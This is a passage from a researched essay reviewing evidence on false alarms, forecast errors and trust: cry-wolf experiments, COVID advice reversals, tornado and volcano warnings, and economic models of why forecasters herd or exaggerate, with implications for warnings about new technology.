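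Bolton and Katok then estimated how players reacted to earlier mistakes. Each wrong forecast reduced the odds that a player would follow the next call to take the siren action, by about 5% for players who saw probabilities and about 9% for those who saw only recommendations. Mistakes had no comparable effect on forecasts that endorsed the usual choice. They suggest that people who lose faith in a forecast fall back on what they would have done without it, so lost credibility hurts a forecaster only when she is asking people to change course. People who warn about a new technology are usually asking for such a change.

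The cry-wolf effect in this game was gradual. Mistakes made players steadily less likely to follow forecasts, but compliance never collapsed. Players also improved with practice, and with the number of mistakes held fixed, their odds of following a siren forecast rose by about 2.5% a round. If the chances of loss were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the forecast was wrong in about one round in three. On that assumption, the effect of practice was slightly larger than the effect of mistakes for players who saw probabilities, and slightly smaller for those who saw only recommendations.

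Bolton and Katok also use "false alarm" unusually broadly, to mean any forecast that went wrong, including reassuring ones followed by a loss, which are really missed events. When protection cost 25, the siren action was to stop paying for it, which is the opposite of heeding a warning. The effect still appeared at both costs, and was somewhat stronger at 75, where a siren forecast was a warning in the ordinary sense.

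A second study, with 118 students, tested whether an explanation could replace the probability. Some players read how the recommendation compared the cost with the expected loss. The explanation weakened the cry-wolf effect a little, but it did not reliably make people more likely to take the right action, and it added nothing for players who already saw the probability. Telling people that experts have taken the risk into account seems to be a poor substitute for giving them the probability.

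### False alarms compared with other mistakes

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, compared false alarms with missed events in an online experiment with members of the British public. In each of ten rounds, representing seasons, participants were told the probability of an extreme climate and received a warning if it was 60% or more. They then said how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection.

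For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, and about 28% of its warnings were false. A second group received forecasts that overstated the danger, so warnings came in most seasons and about 57% of them were false. People in the second group then paid less for protection when a warning came, which is the cry-wolf effect, but paid as much as before when there was no warning.

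Forecasts that understated the danger had the opposite effect. People who had lived through many unannounced bad seasons paid more for protection whether or not a warning came. They rarely saw a warning, and the experiment was designed so that more than four in five of the warnings they did see were false. Judged by the false alarm ratio alone, they had more reason than anyone else to ignore warnings, yet they still paid more. Most likely, they had learned from the missed events that the world was dangerous, and they acted on that belief instead of judging each warning separately. The researchers add that all these effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability, which people continued to follow.

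Changing a forecast seems to reduce trust less than getting it wrong. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency On User Trust*, Burgeno (2019) had 363 students advise schools on whether to close for snow. They saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday, then learned on Wednesday how much snow had fallen. On a six-point scale, their trust averaged 3.35 after an accurate forecast and 2.93 after an inaccurate one. It averaged 3.21 when the two forecasts agreed and 3.07 when they differed. Students trusted a forecast that had changed and come out right (3.25) more than one that had stayed the same and come out wrong (2.96). The reported effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 1.18 for inaccuracy and 0.43 for inconsistency, but these make both effects sound larger than they are because they compare each student's ratings with that same student's other ratings. Measured against the spread between students, the effect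 of inaccuracy was about half a standard deviation.

Students were less likely to act on a forecast that had changed. When Tuesday's forecast was for seven inches of snow, they closed the schools 96% of the time if Monday's forecast had agreed and 69% of the time if it had not. So a forecaster who revises her timetable as the evidence changes will probably keep more trust than one who sticks to a date and misses it, but fewer people may act on the revised forecast.

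In Burgeno's experiment, giving probabilities made no difference to trust. She suggests that this was because the probabilities were unreliable, since heavy snow fell half the time whether the stated chance was 30% or 60%. The benefit that LeClerc found may therefore depend on the probabilities being well calibrated.

Mistakes of timing may also be easier to forgive. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a laboratory study of driving, found that a warning sound that sometimes came at the wrong moment still helped people find a hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner. Warnings that sometimes sounded when there was no hazard gave no benefit. These results come from separate experiments that also differed in how common hazards were, and a badly timed beep is very different from a forecast that comes true thirty years late. Still, the results fit the idea that a missed date damages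 a forecaster's credibility less than a false alarm does.

### When scientists revise what they said

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study scientists whose forecasts and advice changed in public. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, varying how politicians and the media described models projecting the epidemic's course. Playing down the uncertainty raised support in the short term, but Kreps and Kriner warn that later reversals "may temper these effects or even reduce scientific trust".

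*Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), Cornell University's account of the research, reports that stressing the most alarming projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. It also reports that a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged the models lowered support for using them to guide reopening by 13%. Similar criticism from Republicans made no difference, apparently because people expected it. So the damage from a mistaken forecast probably depends partly on who points out the mistake, and an ally of the forecaster can do more harm than a known opponent.

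*'Follow the science'*, a study of British and American opinion during the pandemic, found that people who strongly agreed that scientists had made faulty predictions about infections trusted scientists almost 1.9 points less on an 11-point scale. This gap is large, but it is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted scientists were presumably more likely to call their predictions faulty.

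Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*, had people read short passages on masks, distancing and the spread of the virus. Half read that the advice had stayed the same, and half read that it had changed. In the first study, with 300 people in Canada and the United States, those who read about changes rated the expertise of public health authorities 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale. The Canadians among them were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app, but the Americans were not.

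Their second study, with 1,399 Americans, found that changes lowered ratings of the officials' expertise and trustworthiness by almost the same amount, 0.39 and 0.38 points. Nothing in the passages suggested that the officials had lied, so this is some evidence against the idea that audiences forgive honest mistakes.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

Writers on risk often say that trust is hard to win and easy to lose, usually citing the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). Slovic asked students how imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered their trust far more than good news raised it. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people who gave advice on factual questions also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

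More recent work has found similar results. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes an experiment in which people took advice from an AI system whose answers got worse and later improved. Their trust fell as the errors mounted and did not fully recover when the advice got better. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which large early errors lowered trust in a weather forecast and later accuracy did not restore it.

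One weakness of Slovic's comparison is that the good and bad events differ in size. An accident at a nuclear plant is dramatic, while good news is usually a report that something went as it should. This difference could produce the asymmetry even if people gave good and bad news equal weight.

A listener may also have good reason to react more strongly to errors than to successes. Suppose she doesn't know whether an adviser is right 95% of the time or only 70%. A wrong answer is six times as likely to come from the worse adviser, but a right answer is only about 1.4 times as likely to come from the better one, so she would need about six right answers to make up for one wrong one. For warnings about rare disasters, a correct warning should change her trust more than a false alarm does, as with the careful and careless sources in the earlier example. Losing trust faster than gaining it makes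 sense for a source that people expect to be right, such as an engineer who signs off on bridges, but much less sense for a source whose job is to warn about unlikely harms. Audiences that treat both the same way will judge people who give warnings too harshly.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, repeated Slovic's exercise with British people and genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with strong views interpreted the events in line with what they already thought, so supporters of the technology gave less weight to the bad news. Among people without strong views, bad news still had more effect. This suggests that a failed AI forecast would damage credibility most among people who have not yet made up their minds, while committed believers and sceptics would mostly interpret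 the failure to fit their existing views.

### What softens the loss

Gretton and colleagues' second study also tested a remedy. Before reading about the guidance, half of the participants saw a 98-word message that explained that scientists revise their conclusions as better evidence arrives and asked them to imagine being an official who had to give advice on that basis.

| Average rating of health authorities, out of 7 | Advice had stayed the same | Advice had changed |
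|---|---|---|
| Expertise, no message | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Expertise, after the message | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness, no message | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness, after the message | 4.98 | 5.08 |

After the message telling people to expect changes, a change in the advice no longer did any detectable harm. But when people then read that the advice had stayed the same, those who had seen the message rated the officials' expertise lower than those who had not. A forecaster who tells people to expect changes that never come may look less sure of herself than she needs to.

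In every passage where the advice changed, it moved from less caution to more. Gretton and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a move in the other direction would do the same damage. A false alarm is such a move, since officials warn of a danger and then have to withdraw the warning. People might resent the needless worry, or they might forgive an official who erred on the side of safety.

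Another remedy is to admit uncertainty from the start. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half were told that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The other half were told that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" drive down infections. Everyone then read that the best research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%.

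Before the correction, people who heard the cautious announcement trusted the speaker as much as those who heard the confident one, and were as willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards both groups lost trust, but the group that had heard the confident announcement lost more, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). Their willingness to have the vaccine also fell further, by a similar margin. The cautious announcement was wrong too, since 40% lies outside its range, but people seem to have given the speaker credit for saying that the figure might change.

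Earlier studies disagree about whether stating uncertainty protects a forecaster's credibility. Batteux and colleagues report that people who learned of a terrorist attack found intelligence forecasters more credible, and blamed them less, if the forecasters had stated their uncertainty. Investors lost trust in financial forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty and whose predictions then failed. They did not sell, however, which suggests that they blamed the forecaster and not the investment. In a geological setting, there was no evidence that uncertain forecasts protected credibility better than certain ones after an unlikely event.

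The wording of a prediction may explain some of the differences. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) studied how people judge a communicator who calls an event unlikely when the event then happens. People thought less of the communicator, even though the prediction need not have been wrong, since something with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The loss was smallest when the prediction was a number, and it made no difference whether this was a single figure or a range. Many people hear "unlikely" as "won't happen", and "20%" is harder to misremember that way.

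People also seem to trust forecasters more when the uncertainty they describe has limits. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe and colleagues (2019) showed a national sample of Americans forecasts of sea level rise. Giving a best case and a worst case alongside the forecast raised trust in the scientists, but giving only the worst case did not. The gain from the full range also disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could quantify the whole effect, because storm surges are unpredictable. This is discouraging for anyone who warns about technology that does not exist yet, because honest forecasts about it often have no firm upper or lower limit, and the experiment suggests that saying so does not increase trust.

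*Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, communicating uncertainty seems to raise trust in science on average, but that results depend heavily on context and some studies find harmful effects. It attributes some of the inconsistency to differences in samples, measures and designs. To address this, the megastudy tests twenty messages on Americans at once, against the same control group.

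One of the twenty messages, an edited news article, covers the track record of old climate models, which predicted global warming remarkably well despite some flaws. Participants will rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness on scales from 0 to 100, and may give real money to a scientific society. A week later, the researchers will again question the groups given the five most effective messages. They registered this plan in April 2026, before collecting any data. The results should show whether a record of success builds trust, and whether it does so better than, say, describing peer review. But none of the messages describes a failed forecast, so the megastudy cannot compare how successful and failed forecasts affect trust.

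### How far the laboratory is from a technology forecast

In the road-salting game and the token game, players learned the outcome of each forecast almost at once, whatever they had done. A student who salted the roads still saw whether the temperature had fallen below freezing, so nobody in these games could mistake an averted harm for a false alarm, as people may have done after Y2K. Someone who hears a warning about a new technology may instead wait decades to learn the outcome.

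The experiments were also short and the stakes low. Bolton and Katok's players sat through a hundred rounds in about 45 minutes and earned $17 on average. People can learn a forecaster's error rate far faster in such games than in life, which probably makes the cry-wolf effect easier to detect. But no participant had to evacuate a home or give up a job because of a false alarm, and false alarms that disruptive may leave more resentment. Studies of real tornado warnings are better evidence on that point.

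Volunteers in these experiments nearly always judged the source that had made the mistake, so the results are little help in determining whether distrust spreads to other sources. A rare experiment that did measure this spread involved no forecast. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that Trump supporters lost trust in the scientific journal *Nature* when they learned it had endorsed Joe Biden for president. They also came to see American scientists in general as less well informed and less impartial, though this effect was much smaller. Biden supporters' trust in scientists hardly changed.

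That result makes it plausible that one institution's misstep can reduce trust in a whole profession somewhat, at least among people it offends. But unlike an endorsement, which is a choice to take sides, a failed forecast is usually just a mistake. None of these experimenters showed people a broken promise about a technology and then a warning about the same technology from someone else, though most people who now warn about AI did not make the earlier promises about it.

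## Do people in real danger stop heeding warnings after false alarms?

Ignoring a good tornado warning can be fatal, whereas students who ignored a good forecast in the road-salting game lost only virtual money. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so if the cry-wolf effect matters outside the laboratory, it should show up in how people respond to these warnings. Researchers have looked for it in several ways, and their results are hard to reconcile.

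Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where earlier warnings had more often been false, after allowing for such things as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The estimates vary because the study measured the local ratio in several ways.

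Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied trust in the National Weather Service and what people said they would do in an imaginary emergency. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done in a real storm within the past month. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked about 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states similar questions in an online survey. Nearly a thousand of them lived in mobile homes, where tornadoes are especially dangerous.

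| Study | Data | Outcome | Where the local false alarm ratio was higher | Where people thought false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Deaths and injuries | More of both | Not measured |
| Ripberger and colleagues | 4,006 people online, 2012 | Trust and stated intention | People saw the system as somewhat less accurate | Less trust, less intention to act |
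| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people by telephone, 2008–2010 | Recalled action | Less action | No effect |
| Lim and colleagues | About 4,000 people online, 2016 | Recalled action | No effect | More action |

### Why the results conflict

In the telephone survey, a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. But the 804 respondents lived in only 17 counties, one for each storm, and the regression seems to treat them as 804 independent pieces of evidence about the ratio. The researchers also did not control for the strength of the tornadoes, which ranged from the weakest grade to the second strongest. If the counties with many false alarms happened to get weaker tornadoes, people there had less reason to shelter.

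Lim and colleagues covered far more counties, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect that large. For the same ten-point difference, they found odds of action 3% to 6% higher, which could easily be chance. Even the low end of the margin of error is only about 6% lower odds. However, their measure of the ratio is rough. The average respondent's county had fewer than thirteen warnings in the five years they counted, and about 30% of respondents lived in a county where every warning had been false. With so few warnings, the ratio is partly luck, which tends to hide a real effect. Many respondents were probably also recalling older storms than the ones in the telephone survey.

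It is harder to explain why people who reported more false alarms were more likely to act. Each extra point on a 100-point scale raised the odds of acting by about 0.8%. *Socio-meteorology* cites a survey of 640 students in Nebraska that found nearly the opposite, a fall of almost 1% per point. The wording of the question is probably part of the explanation. Lim and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Someone who follows every alert will notice many false ones and may also be quicker to take shelter. In the same surveys, people who rated the alerts as more accurate were also more likely to act, and the two ratings were almost unrelated. If people had based both ratings on the share of warnings that were false, the ratings would probably have been related.

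Most people don't know what share of their local tornado warnings are false alarms. In the telephone survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two out of ten, although more than half of the warnings in most of those areas were false. The southeastern respondents estimated 39% on average, while the actual figure for their counties averaged about 87%, and their estimates did not correlate with the local record. So if false alarms do change behaviour in tornado country, it isn't because people learn the ratio. People may form habits from particular episodes, or something else about the counties may explain the pattern.

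Trust may also shape what people remember. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. Ripberger and colleagues argue that mistakes make the system look inaccurate, which lowers trust and, in turn, willingness to take shelter. But they surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether people distrusted the weather service because they had noticed its mistakes or noticed its mistakes because they distrusted it. They did find that people's impressions partly reflect real experience, though according to *Socio-meteorology*, this was true only of the long-term record, not of recent false alarms.

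The official definition of a false alarm also differs from what residents experience. Until October 2007 the weather service warned whole counties, so the official record counted a warning as a hit even if a family thirty miles from the tornado had sheltered unnecessarily. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under these county warnings, and that the new storm-shaped warnings would cut the warned area by 70% to 75%. The casualty figures come from before the change, and both surveys of recalled action came after it. The cry-wolf effect may have been real in the 1990s and shrunk once fewer people heard warnings about distant storms. This is a guess, but it would fit the results.

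Finally, deaths are an imperfect measure of whether people heeded a warning. The casualty study is valuable because death counts don't depend on people's memories, but some of those who died had probably heeded the warning and had nowhere safe to go. The size of the effect is still uncertain. Simmons and Sutter describe the effect they found as large, while the null result from Lim and colleagues is consistent with at most a small one. None of the studies shows responses to warnings collapsing as they do in the fable.

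### What people say about false alarms

Lim and colleagues also asked why people had not acted on an alert, and let them choose several reasons. The most common, with 1,341 answers, was that the storm was not a threat. Another 868 people said a previous experience had suggested they were not in danger. Only 459 did not believe the alert was accurate, so few people blamed the forecaster. But the 868 answers may also reflect the cry-wolf effect, because a run of harmless warnings would teach people that they are safe.

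When a warning turned out to be false, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 44% said they would be more critical of it, so some must have said both. A slight majority also said they would look for more information before deciding what to do.

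Looking for confirmation of a warning can save lives or waste time, depending on how early the warning comes. KATV (2012), an Arkansas television station, reported that many residents of Joplin, Missouri, had stopped paying attention to the sirens before the 2011 tornado that killed more than 150 people there. They said the sirens "go off for dark clouds". One woman at dinner got a text message about the tornado and then a phone call, and she and her family sheltered in the restaurant. These accounts are weak evidence about causes because they include no comparison with a town where sirens seldom sound, but they suggest that people who have stopped responding to one kind of warning may still respond to another.

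### Hurricanes, and an earthquake that did not come

Leaving home for a hurricane is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a cellar, but two needless evacuations in 1996 did not put residents off leaving in future. Officials ordered evacuations in both Carolinas for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina, missing most of South Carolina. The geographer Kirstin Dow, who studied the response with Susan Cutter, presented the results online in *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998), and *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) summarises them. Residents said that an official order was only one of the things they considered, along with their own circumstances and several sources of weather news.

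There were only two false alarms, and anyone following the storms could see that they were real and had come ashore a little further north. Barnes also points out that people have days to decide how to respond to a hurricane.

Her own postal survey of 419 people living on or beside flood plains in Denver points the same way. Some 78% wanted more flash flood warnings even if that meant more false alarms, and 77% said that one or two false alarms would not reduce their confidence. Only about one in six of those surveyed replied, and people who return a questionnaire about floods probably take floods more seriously than their neighbours. She acknowledges that people may not behave as they say they will. She also cites earlier research in which emergency managers said that false alarms did not shake their own confidence but would shake the public's. If the Denver residents are typical, the managers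 overestimate how much false alarms reduce public confidence.

*Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of the idea that people tire of following official advice, however, notes many reports of people who died in hurricanes, wildfires and mudslides because they had stopped complying after several false alarms. It suggests that some of this may be physical tiredness, since evacuating is exhausting. People who are too worn out to leave again may still believe the warning, and transport or a closer shelter would help them more than a better forecast.

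All these warnings came from official forecasters and concerned familiar hazards. The case closest to a failed technology forecast is Iben Browning's prediction that a severe earthquake would strike near New Madrid, Missouri, on about 3 December 1990. Browning was a business consultant who also described himself as a climatologist. He argued that the sun, moon and Earth would be in line, with the moon unusually close, and that the resulting tides in the Earth's crust would strain long-quiet faults.

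Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but many journalists, some emergency officials and much of the public believed it, or at least acted as if it might be true. LibreTexts' *Memories of the Future*, a textbook chapter, notes that the media took up the forecast even after a panel of experts had examined it. Science Musings (1990), a column published on the predicted day, reported that schools and factories were closing, candles and bottled water were selling fast, and many families had left. No earthquake came. In *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions*, Martello quotes a geology professor who said he and his colleagues were "very angry with the news media".

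The failure seems to have done little harm to later warnings. Atwood and Major studied it in a 1998 paper on the cry-wolf hypothesis, and Trainor and colleagues list that paper among the studies which found that false alarms have little effect on how people see or respond to later warnings.

This is reassuring, but it may not apply when a field's own leading figures made the failed prediction. Seismologists had publicly opposed Browning's prediction before the date, so its failure proved them right, and residents could stop believing him without trusting them any less. The failure was also very weak evidence about the faults, which remain dangerous.

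### When should officials warn?

If false alarms reduce trust, forecasters have a reason not to warn about small risks. Without that concern, they should warn whenever the chance of harm exceeds the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they would prevent, which is the same rule people should use to decide whether to heed a warning. In 2004 Roulston and Smith modified this rule by assuming that some people ignore a source that is often wrong. *Socio-meteorology* summarises their model as showing that the less a society tolerates false alarms, the more certain forecasters should be before they warn.

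Suppose that forecasters who warn readily warn of nine disasters in ten, but their false alarms leave only 60% of people responding. If they waited for stronger signs, they would warn of seven in ten, and 80% of people would respond. Warning readily protects 54% of the people in danger and waiting protects 56%, even though waiting misses three times as many disasters. But if 70% of people responded to the readier warnings, those warnings would protect 63% and be the better choice. The choice depends on how quickly people stop responding as false alarms increase, and the tornado studies disagree about that. Simmons and Sutter infer that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are in doubt to issue the warning.

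Yohei Sawada of the University of Tokyo and two colleagues went further in *Socio-meteorology* by letting trust change over time. They simulated a community by a river for a thousand years. Each year forecasters estimate the chance of a flood and warn if it exceeds a threshold. In the basic version, the community's trust in warnings rises by 0.1 after a hit and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. Its memory of floods jumps after a damaging one and otherwise fades by 2.8% a year. Preparedness is the average of trust and memory, and it determines how much good a warning does:

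damage after a warning = damage without a warning × 0.2^preparedness

A fully prepared community, with a preparedness score of 1, avoids 80% of the damage, and one with a score of 0.5 avoids about 55%. In one simulation run, a string of false alarms in the 430s reduced trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a severe flood in year 452, but it did more damage than it would have if trust had not mattered.

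The researchers then set the cost of precautions to zero. If trust played no part, the best policy was to warn at the slightest sign of a flood, because a needless warning cost nothing. If false alarms lowered trust, a fairly high warning threshold was best, even though a false alarm still had no immediate cost. Trust mattered most in places with high levees, where floods are so rare that people forget them and forecasters seldom get a chance to issue a correct warning.

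The researchers concede that data do not fully support their assumptions about trust, and the tornado record suggests that the basic version is too harsh. When three in four warnings are false, every four warnings bring one gain of 0.1 and three losses of 0.1, so trust would have run out long ago. Leaving missed events aside, trust holds steady only if

gain from a hit ÷ loss from a false alarm = false alarm ratio ÷ (1 − false alarm ratio)

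If 75% of warnings are false alarms, each correct warning has to count three times as much as a false alarm to offset them. At 95%, it has to count nineteen times as much. People who live with tornadoes apparently either give correct warnings more weight or forgive a false alarm when the sky looked dangerous.

A warning system can fail even among people who have never experienced a false alarm. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model an authority that receives an uncertain sign of danger and an employee who sees only whether the authority orders her to leave. Suppose a real threat exists on 1% of occasions and the authority's detector is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an order to leave then implies only an 8% chance of real danger. An employee who leaves only when the chance is at least 10% will stay, and an authority that foresees this has no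 reason to give the order. If the detector is right 99% of the time, the chance rises to 50% and she leaves. Better detection therefore helps more than any choice of threshold for ordering an evacuation. The model also supports announcing drills in advance, so that employees take unannounced alarms seriously.

The most recent of these models favours warning early. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, ran a machine-learning system over past seismic records from five volcanoes and worked out what its alerts would have cost and saved. Their measure is:

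value = 1 − (cost of false alarms + losses from missed eruptions) ÷ losses with no forecast

Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, killed 22 people in 2019. Researchers assumed that a false alarm there costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five is a catastrophe costing $20 million. They found that alerts would have cut total costs by 36% over a decade. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, alerts would have cut costs by 90%, despite 40 false alarms for a single eruption.

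That is a false alarm ratio of about 98%, and the calculation assumes that everyone obeys every alert. At Ontake, however, the false alarms cost about a tenth of the loss, so the alerts would have paid for themselves if slightly more than one hiker in ten had stayed off the mountain. Officials can also close a trail without persuading every hiker. The saving at Whakaari was smaller, so a larger share of people would have had to obey. The Ontake result also rests on one eruption, and the researchers chose its threshold with hindsight.

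Ardid and colleagues recognise that frequent alerts may wear people out. They propose keeping an alert in force until the risk has been low for several days, so that people do not hear a new alarm with every tremor. Under that plan, Whakaari would have been under alert on 118 of 1,645 days, about 7%. They would also describe alerts as a sign of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings in dry countryside, which people do not take as a prediction that the forest will burn that day. This fits the laboratory finding that people forgive errors more easily when a warning states a probability than when it gives a firm instruction.

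### From storms to technology

A typical respondent in the southeastern surveys lived in a county with two or three tornado warnings a year. The warnings came from an official source and concerned a danger that everybody agrees is real, and people usually knew within an hour or so whether a tornado had come. Warnings about a new technology usually have none of these features. Some of these differences could make people more likely to dismiss later warnings after a false alarm, while others could make them less likely to.

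Two differences suggest that lost credibility would damage technology warnings more than the tornado studies imply. First, a false tornado warning gives people no reason to doubt that tornadoes exist, but a failed warning about a harm nobody has yet seen can make them doubt the hazard as well as the forecaster. Second, people can check a tornado warning by looking at the sky or calling a friend, while someone warned about a dangerous future machine has little to go on except the argument, which they may not be able to judge, and the reputation of the person making it.

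On the other hand, warnings about any one technology are much less frequent than tornado sirens, so fatigue should be less of a problem. Because feedback is slow, fewer warnings are conclusively proven wrong, but fewer are also proven right. Like the forecasters behind the high levees, technology forecasters therefore rarely get the chance to win back trust with a correct warning.

The burden of heeding a warning also falls on different people. A family can decide for itself whether to go down to the cellar, but precautions against a technology usually need laws, or companies willing to give up sales. Ardid and colleagues point out that false alarms at Whakaari hurt tourism operators and visitors, while an eruption without warning hurts the people on the island and the public agencies. A company that has paid for precautions it did not need has good reason to remember the false alarm and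 remind the public of it.

The finding about tornado warnings most likely to apply to technology is that people do not know how often their forecasters are wrong, even though an agency keeps a public score. Nobody keeps a comparable official score for technology predictions, so people who feel that the experts are always wrong are probably influenced more by their general trust in experts and by the failures people still talk about than by the experts' actual record. This is an inference from weather research, because there seems to be no similar survey about technology warnings.

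## Do forecasters lose their standing when they are wrong?

When nobody officially tracks forecasts, how much a mistake hurts a forecaster's standing depends on who notices it and what that audience rewards. The evidence suggests that fame is a poor guide to a forecaster's record. If forecasters regularly lost their audience after being wrong, the public would mostly hear from people with decent records, and a prominent warning would deserve some trust for that reason alone.

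### Why forecasters shade their predictions

Suppose most experts expect robot surgeons in 40 years, but one expert's own evidence points to 10. If she thinks the common view and her evidence are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 25 years.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) explains why a forecaster may not give her honest estimate. Her audience can't see her evidence, but they know roughly how experts weigh their evidence against the common view. If she says 25, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 10. She expects the truth to be nearer 25, so she expects them to conclude later that her evidence was poor. If she says 32 or 33, they will think her evidence pointed to 25, which would make her look better. Wanting to seem well informed is therefore enough to pull her towards the consensus, even though nobody is paying her to agree with it.

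A shrewd audience will realize this and stop accepting her number as stated. In the model, she can then convince people that robot surgeons will come sooner than most experts think, but she can't credibly tell them how much sooner.

The incentive reverses when only the closest forecasters are rewarded. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), the same two economists describe a contest in which the winners split a prize. Few rivals choose dates far from the consensus, so a forecaster who correctly picks one shares the prize with fewer people. She therefore shifts her forecast towards her own evidence, and in a very large contest with these numbers she would say about 21 years.

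The two motives can lead the same forecaster to opposite answers. Suppose everyone puts the chance of some disaster at 20%. A good forecaster's private evidence is right 90% of the time and a poor one's 50% of the time. The two kinds are equally common, and a forecaster who doesn't know which kind she is should expect her evidence to be right 70% of the time. If her evidence points to disaster, Bayes' rule raises her estimate of the chance to 37%.

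If the forecaster's call proves right, her audience should think it 64% likely that she is good, and 17% likely if it proves wrong. Suppose also that nine rivals all predict no disaster, and that the forecasters who turn out to be right share 100 units of public attention.

| What she says | Chance that she is right | Average reputation afterwards (chance that she is good) | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
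| Disaster | 37% | 34% | 37 units |
| No disaster | 63% | 47% | 6 units |

If she cares about her reputation, she will keep quiet, and the public will not learn that the danger has nearly doubled. She will give the warning if she wants attention, but a rival with no evidence would also do better by predicting disaster, averaging 20 units instead of 8. When forecasters compete for attention, a bold warning is therefore weak evidence that the person giving it knows anything.

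*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) cites studies finding that less experienced professional analysts stay closer to the consensus, and that analysts with good records stray further from it. Junior analysts have jobs to lose, while unknown authors and bloggers do not. The idea that unknown forecasters are bold because they have no reputation to lose, while established ones are careful, therefore probably fits pundits better than employees.

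Marinovic and colleagues also report that analysts herd more when the outcome is further away. If the same is true of technology, agreement among established experts about a distant invention is weaker evidence than it looks. But it is unclear which motive is usually stronger. Studies of analysts' forecasts have found exaggeration, while a study of their stock recommendations found signs of herding.

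The pressures also change over a career. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project and wants to look like a fast learner. Valsecchi (2018) explains the reasoning in *Learning from Experts*. At the start, able managers have better information and act on it more strongly, so the manager has a reason to exaggerate what she has learned. Later, an able manager should need few corrections because her earlier information was good. Changing course would suggest that her earlier information was bad, so she sticks to her plan for too long.

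Similarly, a forecaster known for predicting a particular date has a reason to defend it when the evidence turns against it, even if she privately doubts it. Valsecchi also describes a model by Li (2007) in which changing one's mind can indicate ability, because able experts' information improves faster than others'. Which model applies depends on the audience, and forecasters will revise their predictions less often if people treat a revision as an admission of failure.

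### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades, until 2003, collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. They gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average, the experts would have scored better if they had rated all three equally likely. Events they thought impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

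Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues. He divided experts into hedgehogs, who explained almost everything with one big idea, and foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more. Foxes forecast better, but in his explanation hedgehogs give journalists a clear story. This is a correlation, and Tetlock did not track how often journalists called an expert before and after a particular mistake. Still, if mistakes had ended careers in punditry, the most prominent experts should have been among the better forecasters.

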